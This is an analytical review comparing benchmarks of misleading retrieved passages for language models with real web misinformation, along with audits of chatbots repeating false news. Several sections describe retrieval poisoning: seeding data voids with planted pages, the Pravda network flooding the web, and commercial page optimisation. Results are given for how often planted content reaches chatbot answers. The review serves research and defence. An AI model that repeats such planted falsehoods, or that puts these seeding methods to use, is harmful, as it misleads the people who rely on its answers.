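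Some researchers try to make generated evidence more like naturally occurring text by having models imitate real documents. Zhu and colleagues, who planted false conclusions in the work of research agents, told their generator to match the style of each document type, such as a forum post or a paper. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a language model writes evidence for false versions of news stories, and other model calls then review and refine it over five rounds. The refined evidence is longer and may include dates or references to well-known news outlets and journals. Those references could make it more like found text, since 41% of DRUID passages refer to an outside source. But they may not matter much, because such references in DRUID had little relation to how strongly a passage influenced a model. Generated and found text can differ in features that don't affect models, so a list of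 differences can't settle whether test results carry over.

### Conflict with parametric knowledge

Datasets differ in how often a passage conflicts with the answer the model would give without it, and this difference probably does matter. Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, without giving it any evidence, whether each claim was true or false, and counted a conflict when a passage took the opposite side. They report conflict rates of 97.41% for CounterFact, 71.16% for ConflictQA and 58.09% for DRUID, and conclude that conflict is less common in realistic settings.

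The CounterFact and DRUID percentages are for passages that support the claim, but the ConflictQA percentage is for passages that refute it. The full results are below, with the last column calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Supporting passages | Refuting passages | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50% |
| ConflictQA | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50% |
| DRUID | 58.09% | 7.10% | 24% |

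Among supporting passages, DRUID has twice the conflict rate of ConflictQA, but the combined rates for supporting and refuting passages still agree with the paper's conclusion, and by a wider margin than the published comparison. The synthetic datasets have a combined rate of 50% by design, because each claim appears once with a supporting passage and once with a refuting one, and one of the two will conflict with whichever answer the model gives. In DRUID, 24% of the passages that take a clear side conflict with the model's answer, which is 12% of all its passages.

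Even the DRUID rate partly reflects Llama's tendency to call claims false. Without evidence, it called 80% of these claims false, which is a reasonable guess for claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Its answers would then be counted as conflicting with most supporting passages even if it had learned nothing about the subject.

MIRAGE doesn't report how often its edits conflict with what each model already knows. Many of its questions are about well-known subjects, so conflict is probably common. If naturally occurring false passages more often cover subjects a model knows nothing about, tests on well-known subjects could understate the harm.

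### Measuring how much a model uses a passage

To compare models' behaviour on found and synthetic text, Hagström and colleagues devised a score called accumulated context usage (ACU). The model must answer "True", "False" or "None", where "None" means that it can't tell. Let $p_0(t)$ be the probability it gives to answer $t$ without the passage, and $p_1(t)$ the probability with it. The change is measured against the room available for it:

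$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1(t)-p_0(t)}{1-p_0(t)} & \text{if } p_1(t) \ge p_0(t),\\[2ex] \dfrac{p_1(t)-p_0(t)}{p_0(t)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.5, because each covers half the distance to certainty. The score averages the three changes,

$$\text{ACU} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t} D(t)\,\Delta(t),$$

where $D(t)$ is 1 for the answer that the passage calls for and −1 for the other two. A negative score means that the passage pushed the model away from the answer it supports, which the paper calls context-repulsion.

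In one CounterFact example, the claim is that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth, but the passage puts them in Copenhagen, so the right response is "False".

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | $\Delta$ | $D \times \Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| True | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

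These contributions average 0.51, but the paper reports a score of 1.51, which is close to their sum. The published scores seem not to have been divided by three, so they range from −3 to 3 instead of −1 to 1. This doesn't affect comparisons between datasets.

The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, each with a prompt containing three worked examples and with one containing none. These are the average scores:

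| Model and prompt | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Pythia, three examples | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, no examples | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data inflates context use. When the prompt contains no examples, both models use DRUID passages less than those from the other datasets, but with three examples, Llama uses DRUID passages the most. The researchers had tuned the three-example prompts on 390 DRUID samples, which may have favoured that dataset. Even so, Llama's score on DRUID differed more between prompts than its scores differed between datasets.

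The clearer difference is in the models' responses to passages that refute a claim. These passages often produced negative scores on the synthetic sets but rarely did on DRUID. After Llama read refuting passages from ConflictQA, its "True" answers fell by half, from 5,709 to 2,826, and more than half of all its answers became "None". On DRUID, its "True" answers fell by three quarters, from 125 to 30, and only 11% of answers were "None". The real passages seem to have been more persuasive. But they were also more often correct, since many came from fact-checkers, whereas some of the ConflictQA passages argue for invented answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that real falsehoods would persuade a model more easily than synthetic ones.

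### Real posts that mislead

RAGuard comes closer to testing whether results carry over to naturally occurring text. Zeng and colleagues collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and reduced its six-point scale to true or false. GPT-4 extracted keywords from each claim, and a Google search for those keywords returned up to ten Reddit posts. Of the resulting 16,331 documents, the researchers labelled 11,834 irrelevant, 2,685 supporting and 1,812 misleading.

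In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, five models judged the claims under several conditions. The table shows how often they were right. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | No documents | Top document retrieved | Top five retrieved | One misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
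| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |

All the models did worse with retrieved documents than without them, as they did on polluted evidence in MIRAGE, although the loss was only 1 to 6 points. The prompt included a warning that documents might be irrelevant or wrong.

The retriever returned at least one misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it fetched one document, and for 44.8% when it fetched five. But only 29.8% of claims have a misleading document of their own. If these percentages all cover the same claims, some of the retrieved documents must have been labeled misleading for a different claim, and they may have been harmless for the claim they were retrieved for. The rates also come from a collection that the researchers assembled from Reddit, so they don't measure how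 often a live web search returns false pages.

The large losses in the last column are harder to interpret because RAGuard's "misleading" label depends on GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 read each document and judged the claim from it, and the document counted as misleading if that verdict disagreed with PolitiFact's.

If GPT-4 got the hardest claims wrong whatever it read, the documents attached to those claims could still be labelled misleading. Another model that got the same claims wrong would then score badly on these documents without being misled by them. Relabelling with more models wouldn't remove this problem, since they may also get those claims wrong.

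Some of the posts clearly did change answers. One compares job growth in California with the national average, and every system that judged the claim correctly without documents got it wrong after reading the post. The other models' low scores show that the problem was not specific to GPT-4. GPT-4o mini, a close relative of GPT-4, did best. But the paper compares accuracy on the 788 claims that have misleading documents with accuracy on all 2,648 claims. Isolating the effect of the documents would require each model's no-document score on the 788 alone or, better, a count of the correct answers that it changed after reading the documents, as in the misleading rate.

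Another result suggests that documents can lower accuracy even when they aren't misleading. When the models read one of a claim's documents at a time, whatever its label, Claude's accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 51.2%. Only 11% of the documents are misleading. If every pair of claim and document counted equally, Claude must have scored about 53% on the other 89%, so most of the drop came from documents that were irrelevant or even supportive. This may be because the scoring counts any reply other than "true" or "false" as an error. A model that sensibly replied that an irrelevant post didn't settle the claim would be marked wrong.

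### Do the same systems come out on top?

The RAGuard and MIRAGE tests have three models in common, in the same or similar versions. Relative to answering without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini lost 36 points in MIRAGE when all the evidence was polluted, Mistral lost 37 and Llama lost 44. In RAGuard, they lost 21, 36 and 26 points when given a misleading Reddit post. GPT-4o-mini lost the fewest points in both, but the order of Mistral and Llama was reversed. The scores measure different things, and two tests of three models would agree on which lost the fewest points a third of the time by chance.

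*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the DRUID study, makes a broader comparison, testing 11 models on CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions. For Natural Questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer in real Wikipedia passages, using the method of Longpre and colleagues. Those passages are the closest of the three to minimal edits. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that a conflicting passage supported. "Base" models have only learned to continue text, while "tuned" ones have also been trained to follow instructions.

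| Model | Type | CounterFact (templates) | Natural Questions (edited) | DRUID (found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Tuned | 31.7% | 62.8% | 70.3% |
| Command A | Tuned | 100.0% | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tuned | 25.9% | 65.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Tuned | 2.6% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tuned | 25.7% | 54.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Tuned | 4.9% | 59.9% | 43.2% |
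| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 36.0% | 65.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Base | 77.6% | 66.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Base | 53.1% | 41.1% | 11.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Base | 56.5% | 43.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Base | 96.4% | 37.6% | 7.3% |

The absolute rates don't carry over. GPT-4.1 mini almost never followed a one-sentence template but followed more than half of the edited Wikipedia passages.

A rank correlation measures whether rankings carry over. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Calculated from the table, the correlation with DRUID is −0.37 for CounterFact and 0.49 for the edited Wikipedia passages. Edited real passages therefore predicted the models' order on found text better than templates did. But with only 11 models, the true correlation for the edited passages could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8.

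Much of the disagreement comes from the base models. All six tuned models score above all five base models on DRUID, probably because the right response to a "conflicting" DRUID passage is often "None", and base models are bad at declining to answer. Among the six tuned models, the correlation with DRUID is 0.77 for CounterFact and 0.66 for the edited passages. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures give some reason to think that the ranking carries over better among the kinds of model people deploy. However, following an edited Wikipedia passage means adopting a false answer, whereas the response that earns credit on DRUID is usually the sensible one. A model could rank high on both simply because it attends closely to its evidence.

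The ranking of methods looks less stable. The follow-up also tests seven techniques for changing how much a model relies on its passages, the simplest of which is choosing a better prompt from a set of 12. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised reliance on conflicting CounterFact passages from 2.6% to 100%, but lowered reliance from 54.7% to 47.0% on Natural Questions and from 51.8% to 44.7% on DRUID. Hagström and colleagues partly blame the standard CounterFact prompt, which had no instructions or examples, so almost any improvement looked dramatic. A defence against pollution could similarly look effective because of a quirk in the benchmark, such as false passages that never agree with each other.

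### The case for edited passages

Researchers who use edited passages can fairly reply that found text has no matched pairs and so can't show what caused a wrong answer. The DRUID paper acknowledges that its correlations don't show causes and that found text probably contains many confounders, meaning other differences that could explain a result. For example, it found that models relied more on refuting passages from fact-checking sites. That could be because fact-checkers write assertively, address the claim directly or give several arguments, and the data can't separate these explanations.

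Annotators also disagree about how to label naturally occurring text. Agreement between DRUID's annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.71 overall but only 0.50 for claims from the Northern Irish fact-checker. With minimal edits, such as changing 1912 to 1921, the editor knows which passage is false.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows what researchers can measure when they control which passages are altered. Fasolino altered passages from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and gave them to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model was fooled 0.4% of the time with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. In an earlier version of the study, a programming error had put one altered passage into the condition that was meant to have none. Fasolino fixed the error, reran the test and logged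 how many passages the program had actually changed, which would be impossible for a set of Reddit posts.

Newer tests extend the same control beyond small edits. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) matches true and false passages on domain, topic and format, and presents each at three levels of apparent credibility. *FutureBench* (2026) pairs every question with a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer, all of similar length and in a news style. A language model wrote 96.8% of the false passages outright, and the other 3.2% came from changing a number or a name. Writing whole passages avoids leftover clues like the conference in the UN Charter example, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text is the same.

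Matching is also imperfect in practice. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares false passages with true ones on the same subject, but the true passages were 11–40% shorter for most types of misinformation on two of its three question sets. Longer passages were associated with fewer errors in that experiment, so the mismatch probably made the false passages look slightly less harmful than they were. Having a matched control made it possible to estimate this effect.

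Matched pairs can show that falsehoods lowered a model's score on one set of passages, but they don't establish that the effect would be the same size on another set. Falsehoods in the other set may be easier to spot or matter less to the answer, and tighter controls within the first set won't reveal those differences.

### What a direct comparison would look like

RAGuard and DRUID test verdicts on claims, not long answers. Each verdict is usually based on one or a few passages, so a single misleading post can make the whole response wrong. A long answer could repeat one false detail and still be mostly right, or include a note that its sources disagree.

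A direct test could match found pages with edited copies, making edits in both directions. Suppose researchers found a real web page that gave Turing's birthplace as Manchester. They would make a corrected copy by changing only the city. They would also take an accurate page about him and make a false copy by changing only his birthplace to Manchester. Both pairs would contain the same false claim, but it would come from the original page in one pair and from the researchers' edit in the other.

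Let $S$ be the score of the answers that a model writes from each set of passages. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{edited}} = S_{\text{accurate original}} - S_{\text{falsified copy}}, \qquad L_{\text{found}} = S_{\text{corrected copy}} - S_{\text{false original}}.$$

If the two losses were about equal, the model would be using edited and found falsehoods in the same way. Rewriting could distort the comparison, since the false passages are rewritten in the first pair and the true passages in the second. If rewriting alone lowers the score by $r$ points, it adds $r$ to the first loss and subtracts $r$ from the second, so the gap between them shifts by $2r$. The true rewrites suggested earlier as a control for MIRAGE could be used to estimate $r$.

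To avoid RAGuard's circular labels, people would need to mark the false claims before any model read the pages. The sample would also need to include false pages that turn out to mislead nobody. Researchers could then count how many of the marked claims each long answer repeats, instead of relying on F1 alone. Running the MIRAGE models and the competing defences on both pairs would show whether their ranking stays the same.

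The hardest part of building a test from naturally occurring text would be finding enough false pages. A fully polluted set in the MIRAGE format needs 20 per question, and many questions may not have 20 different false pages online. The test might have to use only one or two among mostly accurate results, which may be closer to what users encounter.

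## What polluted retrieval looks like on the open web

Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary search results is false. Most of the evidence about live systems concerns the answers they give. An auditor picks a false claim that is circulating online, asks several chatbots about it and counts how many repeat it. The claims and searches are real, but the auditor seldom sees everything the chatbot retrieved, so it is often unclear whether a false answer came from a web page, the model's training or the wording of the question.

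### How often chatbots repeat false news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs such audits regularly. Its best-known result is that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The table adds the July 2025 results from its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder.

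| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of corrections also rose over the year, from 51% to 65%. In its July audit, NewsGuard reported a "fail rate" that counts both false answers and non-answers. By that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts, but the false share of the answers they gave rose from 26% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

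NewsGuard attributes the increase to live search, saying chatbots with search access stopped declining questions and began to draw on unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the models and the false claims also changed over the same year. Isolating the effect of search would require a baseline without retrieval.

The rates also swing from month to month. The fail rate fell by 15 points between June and July 2025, and the share of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August. Each audit covers few claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In a test of that size, a single claim that every chatbot repeated would add ten points to the rate.

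Averages also hide large differences between products. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%, while Perplexity, which had corrected every claim a year earlier, repeated almost half. A product's rate can depend heavily on the questions. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard found a rate of 37% for the French company Mistral, but the newspaper Les Echos asked about France and the Macrons and found 58% in English and 31% in French.

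### Chatbots against ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines to see whether people would do better with a list of links. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" asked about a site that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

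*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked foreign propaganda narratives about three-quarters of the time. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed in 12 of 180 responses (7%), and search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%).

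The 62 AI summaries that appeared above search results also debunked most of the narratives, but failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were usually right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and usually failed.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair for estimating how often ordinary users meet propaganda, but NPR was testing what happens when they ask about it. A bigger problem is that the 180 responses cover only 15 narratives, with one attempt per question for each chatbot, so the gap between 7% and 15% is less certain than the number of responses suggests.

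The count of search pages is also the closest thing to a natural rate of fully polluted evidence. For questions built around state propaganda, every relevant link on 15% of first pages just repeated the falsehood. The fully polluted sets in the MIRAGE protocol are therefore an extreme case, but one that occurs in real searches.

Some answers were both misleading and helpful. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI attributed a false claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. The answer did add that no official source seemed to confirm the number, but only in its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped before then would come away misinformed.

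### What ordinary queries return

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran the largest study of everyday searches, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending queries into Google. An AI Overview, Google's summary at the top of the results, appeared for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the pages its overview cited.

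| Relation of the claim to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Absent from the pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a page | 2.7% |
| Pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The 11% of claims without proper support come to about 1.4 per overview. Few readers are likely to catch them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of overviews on medical questions, notes that people who see an overview rarely check it against its sources.

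None of this measures pollution directly, because a claim copied from a false page would count as supported. The last row is more useful for comparison with mixed evidence sets, because it suggests that cited pages rarely conflict openly. But Google chose those pages and may have left out others that contradicted them.

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of each website from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings. The pages that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of results. An earlier study, which sorted websites into broad classes, found the opposite. The new scores cover only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page links. Most of the unscored pages are on social media platforms or companies' own websites.

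### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of reliable pages?

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. The network writes almost nothing itself, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Axios article also reports that about 40 of the sites have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

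In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web so that its claims would end up in training data or search results.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), offered a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics on which few reliable pages exist. Someone who searches for such a topic may find a false page because there is little else to find. The researchers ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

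The two rates, 33% and 5%, come from different prompts and partly different chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Five of their own prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five prompts, their rate would have been only 13%.

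The evidence for data voids is in which prompts produced the citations:

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major outlets have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

If the network had changed how models answer in general, citations should have appeared for well-known claims too. This argument is reasonable but rests on three prompts. It also has a confound, because the obscure prompts closely followed particular Pravda stories, which a retriever would rank highly however many other pages there were. To separate scarcity from relevance, researchers would need to keep the prompt the same and vary the number of reliable pages.

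A false page that a search returns because of a data void may still have been seeded deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbot answers, treats voids and seeding as parts of one tactic, in which hostile states target the voids. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that disinformation exploits data voids once fringe outlets have repeated a narrative often enough. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of how well other outlets cover the subject.

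An experiment has since shown that seeding a data void can work. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found or created 56 thinly covered topics and published their own page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses, and in 42% when the site hosting it had medium or high visibility. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. Of the responses that used or cited the page's content, 27% included a warning.

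These rates measure exposure rather than belief, because a response that cited the page to dismiss it would also count. The study has no matching set of well-covered topics, so it can't show how much the void contributed. It does show that a single page can reach the answer without a network of 150 sites.

Fact-checks may help where little reliable information exists, but the evidence is mixed. Abu-Fadel reports a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other outlets also cover, so the fact-checks may explain only part of the difference. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about claims both before and after it had written about them.

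Counting citations can lead to different conclusions than counting false answers. The think tank FDD (2026) counted citations of state-aligned media because there is no universal standard for judging whether an answer is biased. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, however, nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, while Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Counting citations alone would have wrongly identified Copilot as the main source of falsehoods.

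### Falsehoods that nobody planted for a chatbot

Political propaganda has attracted most of the audits, which says little about how common it is among the causes of pollution.

Commercial manipulation works in a similar way but has a different motive. Guerra and colleagues illustrate the threat with an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa, whose seller invents the name so that no independent page can mention it. Legitimate businesses also adapt their pages to appear in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimisation, so adapting a page this way is not evidence of dishonesty. It is unknown how often sellers use the practice to spread false claims.

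Even the most trusted sites can publish honest mistakes. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a case in which reliable outlets carried a false claim about a Chinese military cargo plane travelling to Iran, and their coverage filled the search results. A defence based on website reputation would have made this error more likely to get through. In other cases pages merely disagree. One conflict in the Google study was over whether Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2023 or 2024.

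Outdated pages can cause errors even when everything on them is accurate. One overview in the same study gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars. A cited page gave that time, but for the 2025 ceremony. The checking program labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported, so the 11% figure leaves out at least some errors of this kind.

In the best-known case of satire read literally, a Google overview in May 2024 recommended eating a small rock every day. The advice came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Google later explained that hardly any serious pages addressed the question and that a geology software company had republished the joke on its own website. The failure therefore involved a data void and copying as well as satire, and the copying had removed the newspaper's name as a clue that the advice was a joke.

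Machine-written text makes copying easier. The Decoder gives a NewsGuard count of 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, but that count doesn't show how often the sites appear in search results, and some of what they publish may be true. Repetition matters more for retrieval. NewsGuard found Copilot citing AmigoNews.net for the claim that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach their president. The site belongs to a network of 13 that is run by Chinese state media employees, according to the French government's watchdog. A program that counts web domains would treat 13 such sites as 13 sources, but a model that examines where a number came from can avoid this mistake. When ChatGPT was asked in the NPR test about what seems to be the same petition, it answered that the figures appeared to originate with Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

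### True material in a false context

Online misinformation often presents unaltered material in a false context, whereas minimal edits change the words of a passage. For *AMMEBA*, a Google survey, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had people annotate misinformation involving images, audio or video over two years, drawing on a large collection of published fact-checks. Simple manipulations of context were the dominant kind, despite the growth of AI-generated content. A typical example would be a genuine photograph of an old flood with a caption saying it was taken in another city last week.

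Accurate text can mislead similarly when it is about the wrong time, such as a passage giving the end time of last year's Oscars or a jobs figure from the wrong decade. None of the four MIRAGE families includes such errors, because each requires the editor to alter the passage. If these errors are as common in text as in images, the protocol misses a large part of the problem.

The survey's findings about images may not apply to text. Altering a photograph convincingly used to take skill, while captioning it falsely takes none. With text, changing a date is as easy as misusing a true one. A photograph also seldom states when and where it was taken, but an article usually gives a date and place, so a careful reader or model can notice a mismatch. The survey covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, and image generators have improved since 2024. It is good evidence that real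 misinformation need not contain an altered fact, but weak evidence about how much false text contains none.

### The protocol and the web compared

The table compares the evidence in the MIRAGE protocol with what live searches seem to return. "Harder" means that it is harder to write an accurate answer from the protocol's evidence than from the web's.

| Feature | MIRAGE protocol | Open web | Effect on difficulty |
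|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false passages | 0%, 50% or 100% | Unknown in general; for questions about state propaganda, 15% of first pages had only false relevant links | Harder at 50% and 100% for most questions |
| Agreement among them | A model edits each passage separately, so shared falsehoods are probably uncommon | Networks and copied articles repeat the same claim | Easier, especially for defences that count supporting sources |
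| Source identity | Copies of whatever pages Google returned; unclear whether they keep their web addresses | Fringe sites, impersonated outlets and sometimes reliable outlets in error | Unknown |
| Rank | Random positions in the mixed sets | Depends on visibility and on how many other pages match the question | Unknown |
| Writing style | Neutral and encyclopedic, with no satire or citations | News reports, forum posts, jokes, propaganda and advertising | Unknown |
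| Topic | Mostly established people and subjects | Often breaking news or obscure claims | Easier, because models can recall more |
| Reliable pages | Ten unedited passages in mixed sets and none in fully polluted ones | Plentiful for most subjects, scarce in data voids | Harder than an ordinary search, easier than a data void |

The protocol most clearly exaggerates the share of false passages. A real search for Turing would return mostly accurate pages. The large score drops that Eletter and colleagues report therefore describe what would happen if such results turned false, not what search engine users should expect.

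The effect of source identity is uncertain because it depends partly on whether models use it. If the false copies keep the addresses of Wikipedia and Britannica, they look more trustworthy than most falsehoods on the open web. But models may make little use of such cues. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, models were told to summarise two sources, one from an encyclopedia or *The New York Times* and one from Reddit, and to ignore the unreliable one. The Reddit text still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to another model that graded them.

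Averaging over random positions could make the test easier or harder than real retrieval. A false page about a famous person would probably rank low, if it appeared at all. In a data void, it may come first, which is where a single false article did so much damage in Shah and Ozgur's experiment. It is equally unclear whether the style rules make the test easier or harder. A neutral tone removes the warning signs of an angry post or an obvious advertisement, but the ban on satire and citations removes two things that might mislead a model.

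When judging a defence, the topic and the supply of reliable pages about it matter most. The MIRAGE defence falls back on parametric knowledge, which works for Turing because the model's training data included many accurate pages about him. In a real data void, the shortage of reliable pages that let the false page through probably affected the training data too. A model asked about Ulvexa has nothing to recall, so its best response is to say that no reliable information exists. That response would get a VeriScore of zero because it contains no supported claims.
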